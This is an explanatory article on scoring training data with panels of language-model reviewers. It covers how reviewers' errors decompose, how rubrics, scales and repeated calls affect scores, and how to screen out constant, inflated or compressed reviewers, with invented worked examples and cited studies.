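# Scoring Training Data with a Panel of Language-Model Reviewers: How Reviewers Are Screened and Their Scores Combined

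## What a panel of model reviewers does

A panel of model reviewers is a set of language models that independently score the same pieces of work, such as answers to questions, essays, computer programs or research proposals. A developer combines the scores for each piece into one number and uses these numbers to train another model. Each piece is called an *item*, and its number is its *scalar label*. A *reviewer* here means a language model together with its prompt, scoring instructions, scale and settings, because changing any of these can change the scores. Research papers usually call a reviewer a "judge".

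Combining several reviewers' opinions helps when the reviewers make different mistakes. Language models often make the same mistakes as each other, and some are poor reviewers for a given task, so much of the method consists of checking the reviewers before averaging their scores.

### Why training needs a number for every item

In reinforcement learning, a model writes outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. The model writes new outputs throughout training, and every output the algorithm learns from needs a reward. Filtering a data set to keep only the better items also requires a score for each item.

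*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI met this need for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. It used the rankings to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. OpenAI then used these numbers as rewards to train InstructGPT on about 31,000 separate prompts without human labels.

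Human scoring is expensive at scale. At five minutes an item, scoring a million items once takes about 83,000 hours, a full working year for a team of forty. Model reviewers remove most of this limit. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of essay scoring, Sunkavalli (2026) had up to twelve models score each of 2,377 student essays at least three times. Including side experiments, the models did more than 100,000 scorings.

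### How a model scores an item

The developer writes a prompt that contains the task, the item, a rubric defining what the scores mean, and a request for a score in a fixed format. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, give the example of a five-point scale from "Very Poor" to "Excellent". A rubric may also ask for separate scores on several qualities, each called a *criterion*, such as correctness and clarity. Sunkavalli's Portuguese prompt listed the five official competencies of Brazil's national secondary-school exam, each scored from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, describe a variant in which the prompt also includes a correct reference answer, which suits factual questions better than open-ended essays.

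The main alternative is comparison, in which a reviewer is given two items and picks the better one. If a reviewer rates everything a point too high, the error cancels out in a comparison but stays in a single score. Chen and colleagues also note that a model scoring one item at a time tends to favour certain scores. In comparisons, though, models often favour whichever item comes first or last. The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of items. Nine outputs make 36 pairs and a million make about 500 billion, so a developer has to sample the pairs and then fit a model that converts preferences into scores, as OpenAI did with its reward model. Scoring one item at a time takes one call per reviewer per item, and each call returns a number.

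### What goes into a score

A simple model shows which faults a panel can repair. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score that reviewer $j$ gives item $i$:

$$s_{ij} = q_i + b_j + c_i + e_{ij}$$

- $q_i$ is the quality of the item, which is what the developer wants to know.
- $b_j$ is the reviewer's *severity*, its steady tendency to score lower or higher than a reference. In this notation a harsh reviewer has a negative value and a lenient one a positive value.
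- $c_i$ is the shared error: anything other than quality that moves all the reviewers' scores for this item together, such as length or neat formatting.
- $e_{ij}$ is the private error, the remainder that belongs to one reviewer's score of one item.

In an invented example, a panel of five reviewers, A to E, scores research proposals from 1 to 10. One long proposal has a true quality of 6, but all five reviewers score long proposals a point too high.

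| Reviewer (invented) | Quality | Severity | Shared error | Private error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 6 |
| C | 6 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 8 |
| D | 6 | +2 | +1 | −1 | 8 |
| E | 6 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 8 |
| Average | 6 | +0.4 | +1 | 0 | 7.4 |

The developer sees only the last column. The average of 7.4 is 1.4 points too high, and the table shows where the extra points come from.

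Averaging the reviewers' scores reduces private error. In the example, the private errors cancel exactly only by luck. If the private errors of $m$ reviewers are independent and have equal variance, their average has $1/m$ of the variance of a single reviewer's error, and so $1/\sqrt{m}$ of its typical size. With five reviewers, the typical private error is about 45 percent of a single reviewer's.

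Averaging the reviewers' scores also averages their severities rather than removing them. Here the mean of the five severities is 0.4. If all five reviewers score every proposal, each proposal's score includes the same 0.4 and the ranking doesn't change. The ranking can change when different proposals are scored by different sets of reviewers. If reviewer D returns no score for one proposal, the mean severity of the remaining four is 0, so that proposal loses 0.4 points relative to the others only because a score is missing.

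Averaging does not remove an error that all the reviewers share. Every reviewer added a point for length, so the average is also a point too high, and using five hundred reviewers of the same kind would not change that.

All of these errors are large in practice. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured part of the private error by asking for the same scores 50 times, and attributed 44.7 percent of the variance in scores to differences between repeated calls on the same question. The margin of error on one score was about 1.2 points either way, so an 8 for one answer and a 9 for another is weak evidence that the second is better. Some private error also repeats from call to call, as when a model misreads one essay the same way each time. Calling that model again makes the score steadier but no closer to the truth. Sunkavalli found that repetition made the models consistent with themselves but,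 on most of the essay sets, not as accurate as a second trained human. Adding different reviewers reduces both kinds of private error.

The harshest and most lenient of Sunkavalli's twelve models differed in severity by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, but all twelve had correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer who looked only at the correlations would have missed the gap, because adding a constant to all of a reviewer's scores doesn't change their correlation with human scores.

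Specialists in measurement have a more careful version of the model, which does not assume that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to nine recent language models that rated social media comments for hatefulness on a ten-question survey. Their many-facet Rasch model describes the odds that a rater picks one response category over the category just below it:

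$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

The terms are the hatefulness of the comment ($\theta$), the difficulty of the survey question ($\delta$), the severity of the rater ($\alpha$, positive for a rater with a high bar) and the threshold for step $k$ of the scale ($\tau_k$). The equation has no term for error that raters share. If a developer fits it to model scores alone, that error becomes part of the estimate of $\theta$ and looks like a property of the comment.

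Shared error also limits what a bigger panel can do. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, write the variance of the averaged error of $m$ reviewers, drawn at random from a fixed pool, as

$$V_m = C + \frac{V_1 - C}{m}$$

where $V_1$ is the average variance of a single reviewer's error and $C$ is the average covariance between the errors of two reviewers. As $m$ grows the fraction vanishes and $C$ remains. If $C$ were 40 percent of $V_1$, five reviewers would bring the variance down to 52 percent of its starting value and 32 reviewers to 42 percent, so the last 27 would buy very little. Measured correlations are high enough for this to matter: *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the worth of one nine-member panel at about 2.18 independent reviewers.

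The developer also cannot find the shared error by studying how the reviewers agree. Shin and Sala (2026) prove this in *VoirDire* for a simplified case with one quality factor, one nuisance factor such as length, and no private error. Each factor moves the panel's scores in its own direction. Rotating the two directions together leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so the developer cannot tell which direction is quality, even with unlimited scores. The developer also needs an assumption, a set of items of known quality, or an experiment that changes an item's length but not its quality.

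By default, *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates the scores into several common factors and treats the strongest one as quality. This assumes that quality is the main thing the reviewers have in common. Where that is doubtful, one of the alternatives in *CARE* is to use a small set of items that people have rated.

### Three questions about each reviewer

Before pooling the scores, a developer can ask three questions about each reviewer's record. Psychologists asked versions of all three about human raters long before language models existed.

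If Reviewer D gives nearly every proposal an 8, an 8 from D is little evidence that a proposal is good. The score model above does not account for this, because it assumes that every reviewer's scores rise point for point with quality. A developer can check for the problem by measuring *spread*, how widely a reviewer's scores vary across items. An older name for too little spread is range restriction. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) traces the concept to a 1922 paper by Kingsbury, which described raters' "fear of making distinctions" as well as raters who score everyone high or low. The usual measure was the standard deviation of a rater's scores. Saal and colleagues warned that scores can bunch anywhere on a scale, at the top as easily as in the middle. They also objected to calling a rater lenient because the average score was above the midpoint, since the people rated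 might be good. Similarly, a model reviewer with an average of 8 may be lenient, or the proposals may deserve it. To tell which, a developer needs *anchor items*, which already have a trusted human score.

The developer also needs to check that a reviewer's scores follow quality, because random scores would have plenty of spread too. This check requires *probe items*, whose quality is known beforehand, such as sound proposals and versions of them with a serious flaw added. A reviewer with good *discrimination* scores the sound ones higher. Psychologists call this known-groups validity and usually trace it to Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). If two groups ought to differ in what a test measures, their scores ought to differ too. Probe items also supply some of the outside information that Shin and Sala's proof requires, provided the good ones are not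 also the longer ones.

A reviewer may give separate scores for correctness and clarity that both reflect one general impression of the item. This is called *halo*. Its absence is *metric isolation*, which means the score for a criterion responds to that criterion and not to the others. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described halo in 1920, after finding, among other things, that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which seemed far too high. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned such cases into a general requirement, now called discriminant validity. A test can fail it by correlating too well with tests of something else. For raters, they proposed checking that two raters' scores for the same trait agree better than one rater's scores for two different traits. Many of the published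 ratings they examined failed this check.

### From screened labellers to panels of models

Developers were already screening the people who supplied training labels before models took over the work. For InstructGPT, OpenAI compared candidates' flags for sensitive content and their rankings of outputs with its researchers' own. It also had candidates write answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Ouyang and colleagues report soft cutoffs at 75 percent agreement and an average grade of 6. The final choice was partly subjective, because candidates also described which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The screen did not visibly produce a more uniform group. Labellers who had passed it agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent for a separate group hired without it. The screen may still have worked, since it tested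 for sensitivity to harmful content, which agreement between labellers measures poorly.

The best-known form of the model panel dates from 2024, when Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere proposed a "Panel of LLm evaluators". Others had pooled large models a year earlier to compare pairs of outputs. The Cohere panel used three smaller models from three developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each model scored the items independently, and the panel combined right-or-wrong judgements by vote and scores from 1 to 5 by averaging. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human graders, corrected for chance, was 0.763, against 0.627 for GPT-4, then the usual choice for a single reviewer. The panel cost seven to eight times less to run.

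The models are long out of date, and the result was less one-sided than those figures suggest. A prompt that told GPT-4 not to overthink raised its agreement to 0.725, and on another question set Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel it belonged to. The gain from pooling thus depended on how well the developer had set up each reviewer and on who sat on the panel. Verga and colleagues left the choice of members to future work. A developer who takes up that choice works in roughly this order:

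1. Set up the reviewers and collect their scores.
2. Check the distribution of each reviewer's scores.
3. Test whether each reviewer separates good work from weak.
4. Check that it scores each criterion on its own.
5. Remove or repair the reviewers that fail.
6. Combine the remaining scores into one label per item.
7. Train on the labels.

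## Setting up the reviewers and collecting their scores

The developer chooses each reviewer's model, prompt, rubric, scale and settings before scoring starts, and keeps them the same for every item.

### Choosing the models

Recent panels are small and mix models from several companies. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on the foundations of early literacy, used three reviewers: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used five to score an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Mixing model families helps because models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes, but how much it helps depends on how the developer combines the scores.

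Rewording a model's prompt to create another reviewer is a poor substitute for adding a different model. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, started with two small models as reviewers, then added four more by giving the same models differently worded prompts. The average correlation between the reviewers' errors rose from 0.80 to 0.85, and the combined score agreed slightly less with human ratings.

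When a developer downloads a model and runs it locally, confidential items stay in-house, the version cannot change unannounced, and the developer can read the probabilities behind each score. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, chose six downloadable models partly because funders are unlikely to send unpublished proposals to an outside company.

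The developer should also compare the panel with the model that will train on its scores, because earlier research found that models can recognise their own writing and tend to favour it. DeShong and colleagues tested for this by comparing each suspect reviewer with a control reviewer from another family, and no reviewer met their criterion for favouritism.

### Writing the rubric

A good rubric describes every level of the scale. If the prompt only asks for a score from 1 to 10, each model applies its own standard for a 6. Sandström and Thelwall had their models score 142 fellowship proposals sent to the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1994, using the council's descriptions of each score. For methodology, a 2 meant suitable material and a conventional method fit for purpose. A 4 required original or hard-to-get material, or a technically original method that the applicant had developed.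 The rubric in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) also lists faults that lower the score, such as contradictions and unjustified final answers.

Clear rubric descriptions can matter more than asking a model to reason before it scores. *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality* (2026) compared a model's ratings of teaching questions with human ratings. Under the initial rubric, the two agreed on whether a question was open-ended 55.7 percent of the time. Asking the model to work through the rubric before choosing a level raised agreement to 63.0 percent. Rewriting the rubric alone raised it to 83.3 percent, and doing both worked best.

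A model may still not follow the descriptions. The models in the Swedish study mostly gave high scores regardless of the rubric, and Sandström and Thelwall used only the rankings. The rankings matched the experts' only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.22. The correlation between two expert panels that had scored the same proposals was 0.62.

A rubric can also make scores worse. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two models with experts on four criteria, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance, but −0.42 and −0.11 on fluency. The rubric may be partly responsible, because it asked for text without formatting problems and every summary was in lower case. It can't be the whole explanation, because untrained human raters' agreement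 with the experts on fluency was also below zero. Liu and colleagues tried a rubric-style prompt on two small models and found it worse than their plain default in all 12 comparisons. A developer can catch such problems early by trying the rubric on a few items with trusted human scores.

Some checks don't need a language model. DeShong and colleagues gave the reviewers only criteria that a rubric could define, and used ordinary code for checks against known facts. For a research proposal, code can check that the budget adds up.

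Once the rubric works, the developer should stop editing it. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems with three different prompts. The wording changed the level of the scores but hardly changed the ranking, with correlations above 0.9 between rankings for the two models tested. The developer should therefore adjust scores collected under different wordings before combining them in one data set. In Sunkavalli's essay study, paraphrasing the rubric barely changed the order of the reviewers from harshest to most lenient in Portuguese, but changed it considerably in English.

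The language an item is written in can also affect its score. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had models score professional translations of the same answers in 23 languages. Average scores differed by about half a point on a five-point scale, and languages with less training data tended to get higher scores. Translating a mixed-language data set into one language removes this difference, but translation errors can then affect the scores. Sandström, who is bilingual, checked every translated Swedish proposal by hand.

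### Choosing the width of the scale

A wide scale allows fine distinctions, but describing each level of a 100-point scale is impractical. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) instead used a scale from 0 to 100 with descriptions for five bands of about 20 points each.

Li, Zhao and colleagues directly tested the effect of the scale's width in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Twelve people and six models scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. All three scales allowed fractions, so differences between them did not come from the number of available scores. Across all tasks, the models' average scores agreed best with the people's on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale, though the best scale varied between tasks. The models were less consistent across scales when the task was subjective, such as rating the quality of a summary.

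Liu and colleagues tried five scoring ranges, from 1–3 up to 1–100, on 30 combinations of model and data set, and each range was the best for at least one combination. In a separate test, they chose the range on one part of the data and used it on another, which gave an average correlation with human scores of 0.187. Always using 1–10 gave 0.181, and always using 1–5 gave 0.149. Tuning the range therefore gained little over a fixed 1–10 in this test, although a poor fixed choice lowered the correlation. A five- or ten-point scale with a description for each level is a reasonable start.

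### What each call contains

Each call should contain one item, because the order of items in a prompt can affect the result. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) describes an early trial in which models ranked several texts at once, in random order. When ranking by humour, one model put the text shown first in last place 39 percent of the time, and another did so 67 percent of the time. With five texts, chance would give 20 percent. The effect was weaker or absent in some other settings, so a developer could not correct for it with one fixed adjustment. Using separate calls for separate criteria can also help, for reasons discussed under metric isolation.

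No reviewer should see another reviewer's score, because averaging reduces private error only when the reviewers' mistakes are partly independent. Suppose reviewer A misreads a proposal and gives it a 9, which is too high. If the prompt for reviewer E includes that 9, E may move its own score towards it, and A's private error becomes a shared one. The average then stays too high, while the closer agreement makes it look more trustworthy. For the same reason, each call should start a new conversation without earlier scores. Human reviewers should also score independently. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated courtroom witnesses, the human annotators who checked the model's scoring did not see its scores.

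The prompt should also leave out who wrote the item and where it came from. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, cites an experiment in which such details changed models' verdicts, though the models' explanations usually didn't mention them. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) hid the names of the tested AI systems from both of its reviewers.

In 1997 Wennerås and Wold used the Swedish proposals to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores from human reviewers. Sandström and Thelwall removed the applicants' personal details from the same proposals before scoring them. This makes criteria about the author harder to judge, since their models had to score "applicant competence" from the proposal text alone. Removing names also doesn't hide a familiar writing style, so a model may still favour its own work.

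### Two ways to read a score

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every possible token. When it is about to write a score, these probabilities form a distribution over the possible scores.

Suppose a reviewer gives a probability of 0.5 to a score of 7, 0.3 to an 8 and 0.2 to a 9. If the developer always takes the most likely token, the written score is 7. The alternative is the probability-weighted mean:

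$$\bar{s} = \sum_k k \, p_k = 0.5 \times 7 + 0.3 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 9 = 7.7$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of score $k$, rescaled so that the probabilities of all allowed scores add up to 1. A second item might get 0.5 on 7, 0.3 on 6 and 0.2 on 5. Both items have a written score of 7, but the second has a lower mean, 6.3, which shows that the model rates the first item higher.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean score with the most likely score, using GPT-4o and three smaller models, all now old. The test data were pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. The mean did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time without reasoning first, using the mean raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0 to 88.0 percent. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from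 72.2 to 79.3 percent.

Most of the gain came from pairs whose most likely scores were tied. On a nine-point scale, this happened for 17 percent of pairs with GPT-4o and 35 percent with Llama, and the mean still picked the better answer in about 70 percent of those ties. Widening the scale to 99 points did not solve the problem, because GPT-4o's ties rose to 20 percent and Llama's fell only to 24 percent.

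Newer work supports using the mean, with limits. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses it as the standard way to read a score. Liu and colleagues found that it beat the written score in most of their usable tests. They also trained a program to combine six reviewers' scores. Its output had an average correlation with human ratings of 0.263 when it used written scores alone, 0.310 with means alone, and 0.367 with both. Adding further details of the distributions raised the correlation by only about 0.01. All six reviewers were small models, so these results do not establish how much the mean helps with the strongest ones.

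The mean also has a theoretical justification. If a model's probabilities match how often people would give each score, the mean is the single number with the smallest expected squared error. Liu and colleagues proved this but did not test whether the probabilities meet that condition. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to a wrong score, the mean will be wrong too.

Some commercial services also return no token probabilities, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) used one that returned them for only the 20 most likely tokens. On a 100-point scale, that leaves out at least 80 possible scores. Some models write "10" as two tokens, a 1 followed by a 0, so the probability of the first token mixes scores of 1 and 10. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids this.

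### Reasoning before the score

A developer can ask a reviewer for an explanation before the score, after it or not at all. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues for putting the explanation first, because a model that has already written a number tends to produce reasons that justify it. The results on teaching questions also support this order.

Wang and colleagues found that having GPT-4o write an explanation before scoring shrank the typical spread of its score distribution from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on their nine-point scale. The mean then moved close to the most likely score and lost much of its advantage over it. With the mean, Llama's accuracy was 72.7 percent with reasoning and 79.3 percent without. For GPT-4o, the difference was less than one percentage point.

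This probably happens because the model commits to one line of reasoning. If a reviewer's reasoning could have led to either a 6 or a 9, it puts nearly all the probability on whichever score it reached. Repeating the call with fresh reasoning and averaging the results can recover some of the lost spread, but it takes more compute.

Evidence since then is mixed. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that the model agreed more closely with people when it gave the score before the explanation. Stopping after the score, the only part needed, cut the output from about 150 tokens to 10. However, that study scored short text continuations from 0 to 2, a much simpler task than finding an error in a research proposal. Reasoning first is the better default for work that needs checking step by step, but for quick impressions the developer can ask for the score alone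 and take the mean. Either way, the order has to stay the same throughout. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), asking for only a label changed far more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did.

### Fixed versions and repeated calls

The developer should request a specific, dated version of each model and save the version that the service reports. Sunkavalli notes that several commercial model names are aliases that the provider can point to a different model, and a new version may score quite differently.

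Scores can vary between runs even when the model version is fixed. One cause is the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely token. At a temperature of 0, it should always pick the most likely one. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had each of four fixed-version models on a commercial service compare the same pairs of answers ten times at temperature 0. Between two runs on one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed about 5 percent.

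Changes in individual scores between runs matter more for training than for ranking models, because a training set uses the individual scores, while a benchmark reports the total. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, rerunning the evaluation without changes altered 21.2 percent of the individual outcomes but moved the total by only about a point.

Averaging repeated calls makes a score steadier, and it also roughly approximates the probability-weighted mean when a service doesn't return the probabilities. In the example above, a sampled score would be 7 in 50% of calls, 8 in 30% and 9 in 20%. The average of five calls would typically fall within about 0.35 points of the weighted mean, 7.7.

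Stable scores can still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of its reviewers, with a correlation of 0.992 between runs, but was also among those most influenced by the order in which the answers appeared. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeating one prompt also does not show how its wording affects the scores, since every call uses the same words.

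Sunkavalli's estimates make it possible to compare extra calls with extra reviewers. On the 1,000-point essay scale, the part of the private error that stayed the same from call to call had a variance of 3,471. The part that changed had a variance of 1,877. If the reviewers' private errors are independent, $m$ reviewers with $k$ calls each have an average private error with variance

$$\frac{3471}{m} + \frac{1877}{mk}$$

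The square root gives its typical size.

| Calls per essay | Typical private error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, one call | 73 |
| One reviewer, three calls | 64 |
| One reviewer, unlimited calls | 59 |
| Three reviewers, one call each | 42 |

Three calls reduce the error much more when each goes to a different reviewer. These figures leave out severity and shared error, which repeated calls do not reduce.

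Studies differ widely in how many calls they average. Sandström and Thelwall averaged five calls per model, and *Judging What We Cannot Solve* averaged 64 in its comparison of prompts. In Sunkavalli's study, nine of the twelve models reached a common standard of repeatability with one call, and the other three needed two. A developer can repeat the calls on a small sample first and make more only where the scores vary a lot. Each repeat must generate a new answer, because some services store answers and may return an old one.

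### Recording answers that cannot be read

A program has to find the score in the model's answer, and sometimes it can't. The answer may spell out "eight", stop before reaching the score or give a number outside the scale. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found no usable score in fewer than 3 percent of answers across seven reviewers. A bad set-up can make the rate much higher. In an early test by Ayyagari, about 24 percent of one model's free-text answers were unreadable, mostly because the model fell into repetition and ran out of space before giving a verdict. Requiring a fixed format with separate fields for the explanation and the verdict brought the rate close to zero.

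A fixed format doesn't guarantee a useful answer. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found models that returned correctly formatted but empty answers. A program that checks only the format would accept those answers.

The developer should keep every raw answer and record how the program got each score from it. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* labels each score with the method that produced it and marks answers without a score "unscored". Sunkavalli used a rule fixed in advance for scores outside the allowed set. In the Brazilian essays, the allowed scores for each of the five competencies were the multiples of 40 from 0 to 200. A score of 100, halfway between 80 and 120, became 80, and the original 100 stayed in the records.

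A missing score should stay missing until the developer has tried the call again. Entering a zero would treat a formatting failure as terrible work, and entering the middle of the scale would record an opinion the reviewer never gave. Dropping the item can also mislead, because if failures cluster on long or difficult items, the remaining data no longer represent the whole set. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* lost 30 of 210 responses to unreadable answers, including every response to two of the questions.

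One safeguard is to run the analysis with and without the items that got malformed answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dear Algo*, tested ways of finding posts to match users' requests and got malformed answers for 8 of 100 requests. They left those requests out for every method, then repeated the analysis with every method scoring zero on them. If a reviewer fails too often, the developer may have to drop it. Sandström and Thelwall left one model out of their full-text results because it gave too few valid scores.

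The items need a similar check. DeShong and colleagues found that one of the two coaching models they compared had produced answers that broke off early, which partly explained its lower scores.

### An invented panel and its scores

The following invented example continues through the later sections. A developer has set up a panel of five reviewers, labeled with the same letters as the five in the earlier example but unrelated to them. Each reviewer scores the correctness of six research proposals from 1 to 10, in one call per proposal, and the table gives the written scores. The developer already knows which three proposals are strong and which three are weak, but does not tell the reviewers.

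| Reviewer (invented) | Strong 1 | Strong 2 | Strong 3 | Weak 1 | Weak 2 | Weak 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 9 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

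## Checking the distribution of each reviewer's scores

Reviewer B gave five of the six invented proposals an 8, whether they were strong or weak. A developer can spot a fault like this by computing a few statistics for each reviewer and each criterion, without knowing the quality of any item.

### What to compute

| Statistic | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Valid share | Readable scores on the allowed scale, divided by all scores requested |
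| Mean | Average of the valid scores |
| Standard deviation (SD) | Square root of the average squared distance from the mean |
| Commonest share | Share of items with the reviewer's most frequent score |
| Top share | Share of items with the highest score on the scale |
| Tie rate | Share of all pairs of items in which both have the same score |

B's scores add up to 47, so the mean is 7.83. Five scores are 0.17 above the mean and one is 0.83 below it. The average squared distance from the mean is 0.139, so the standard deviation is 0.37. Six items make 15 pairs, and B's five 8s account for ten tied pairs, so the tie rate is 67 percent.

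| Reviewer (invented) | Mean | SD | Commonest share | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.00 | 2.16 | 17% | 0% |
| B | 7.83 | 0.37 | 83% | 67% |
| C | 5.83 | 2.54 | 17% | 0% |
| D | 3.00 | 1.41 | 33% | 13% |
| E | 5.83 | 2.54 | 33% | 13% |

All 30 scores are valid and none is a 10, so the table leaves out those two columns.

Reviewer B fails this check because its scores are almost constant. Adding them to a panel average would raise every proposal's score by nearly the same amount.

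D is much harsher than the other reviewers but still usable, because its scores vary and a steady offset is easy to correct with anchor items. However, a very harsh reviewer can reach the bottom of the scale. D has already given one proposal a 1 and could not score a worse one any lower. The developer should therefore also count how many of a harsh reviewer's scores are at the bottom of the scale.

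Reviewer C passes, although its scores are nearly worthless. It gave a 3 to one strong proposal and an 8 to a weak one. Reviewer E scored every strong proposal above every weak one, yet the two reviewers' scores have identical means and standard deviations. Spread is therefore necessary for a reviewer to be useful, but not sufficient.

Some of the spread in a reviewer's scores may be random. If a reviewer's scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 and as much call-to-call noise as in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, their standard deviation would be about 1.5 without that noise. A developer can estimate the noise by repeating the calls for a small sample of items. The remaining spread can still come from something other than quality, such as length.

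Six items are enough for an example but too few for a real check. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the typical error in an estimated standard deviation is about 32 percent with six items and 5 percent with 200.

### What the faults look like

In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) found several of these faults in one data set. They compared 33 reviewer set-ups with 4,501 ratings from workers experienced in the relevant occupations. The workers rated AI answers to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits. Their average rating was 6.97, and they rated 61.1 percent of the answers 7 or higher.

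A *constant* reviewer has a standard deviation near zero and a tie rate near 100 percent. Llama 3.3 70B gave nearly every answer an 8. When the workers had scored two answers to the same task differently, it also scored them differently only 5.1 percent of the time. In those few cases it agreed with the workers on which was better 63.1 percent of the time, which sounds respectable. Counting each tie as half right, as a coin flip would be, brings its accuracy down to 50.7 percent:

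$$0.051 \times 0.631 + 0.949 \times 0.5 \approx 0.507$$

An *inflated* reviewer has a high mean, and often a high top share. In the dental-coaching study, DeShong and colleagues had five reviewers score the same 1,200 answers. Granite 4.2 30B and Gemma 4 31B gave the top score to 82 to 86 percent of the answers on correctness and completeness, while GPT-6.1 Sol gave it to about 30 percent. Since the answers were the same, at least part of the difference must come from the reviewers. When a reviewer gives 85 percent of the items the top score, its scores don't separate the good items in that group from the excellent ones.

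The developer needs to check the scores on every criterion, because one reviewer can behave differently on each. GPT-6.1 Sol was the strictest of the five on correctness, but it gave 96 percent of the answers the top score for following instructions.

Bunching at the top also distorts measures of agreement. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same score to 92 percent of the answers on relevance, where nearly all scores were high, but to only 44 percent on correctness. Their rank correlations were almost equal, at 0.56 for relevance and 0.58 for correctness. Most of the extra agreement on relevance came from both models giving nearly every answer full marks.

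A *compressed* reviewer uses only part of the scale, so its scores have a smaller standard deviation than trusted human scores for the same items. GPT-OSS 120B's average score was only 0.12 points above the workers', the closest of the 33 set-ups, but its standard deviation was 0.83 times theirs. It rated 78.4 percent of the answers 7 or higher, 17 percentage points more than the workers did. A developer who picked the reviewer with the most human-like average would also have picked one of the worst at ordering answers.

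Errors in human scores make them more spread out than the true qualities, so even a perfectly accurate reviewer would have a ratio of standard deviations below 1. If 70 percent of the variance in human scores reflects real differences in quality, that ratio would be $\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 0.84. A ratio slightly below 1 is therefore weak evidence of compression when each item has only one human rating, as in Lyu and Thompson's data.

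A *two-valued* reviewer treats the scale as pass or fail. This may not show in the standard deviation. A reviewer that gives half the items a 3 and the other half an 8 has a standard deviation of 2.5, about the same as E's, but its tie rate is about 50 percent, compared with about 10 percent for a reviewer that uses all ten scores equally often. Lyu and Thompson found a milder case in a small Qwen model they had trained on the workers' ratings. It gave 89.8 percent of the answers an 8 or a 9 and never gave a 7, although only about half of its training ratings were 8s and 9s.

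*Off-scale* scores lower the valid share. DeShong and colleagues allowed five scores from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25, but 8 percent of the time Qwen3.8 27B returned a score between two of these values. They rounded these scores to the nearest allowed value, which changed no reviewer's average on any criterion by more than 0.015. A score of 85 on a ten-point scale is more serious because the model may have used a 100-point scale. If it did, a program that cuts the 85 down to 10 would turn a good score into a perfect one.

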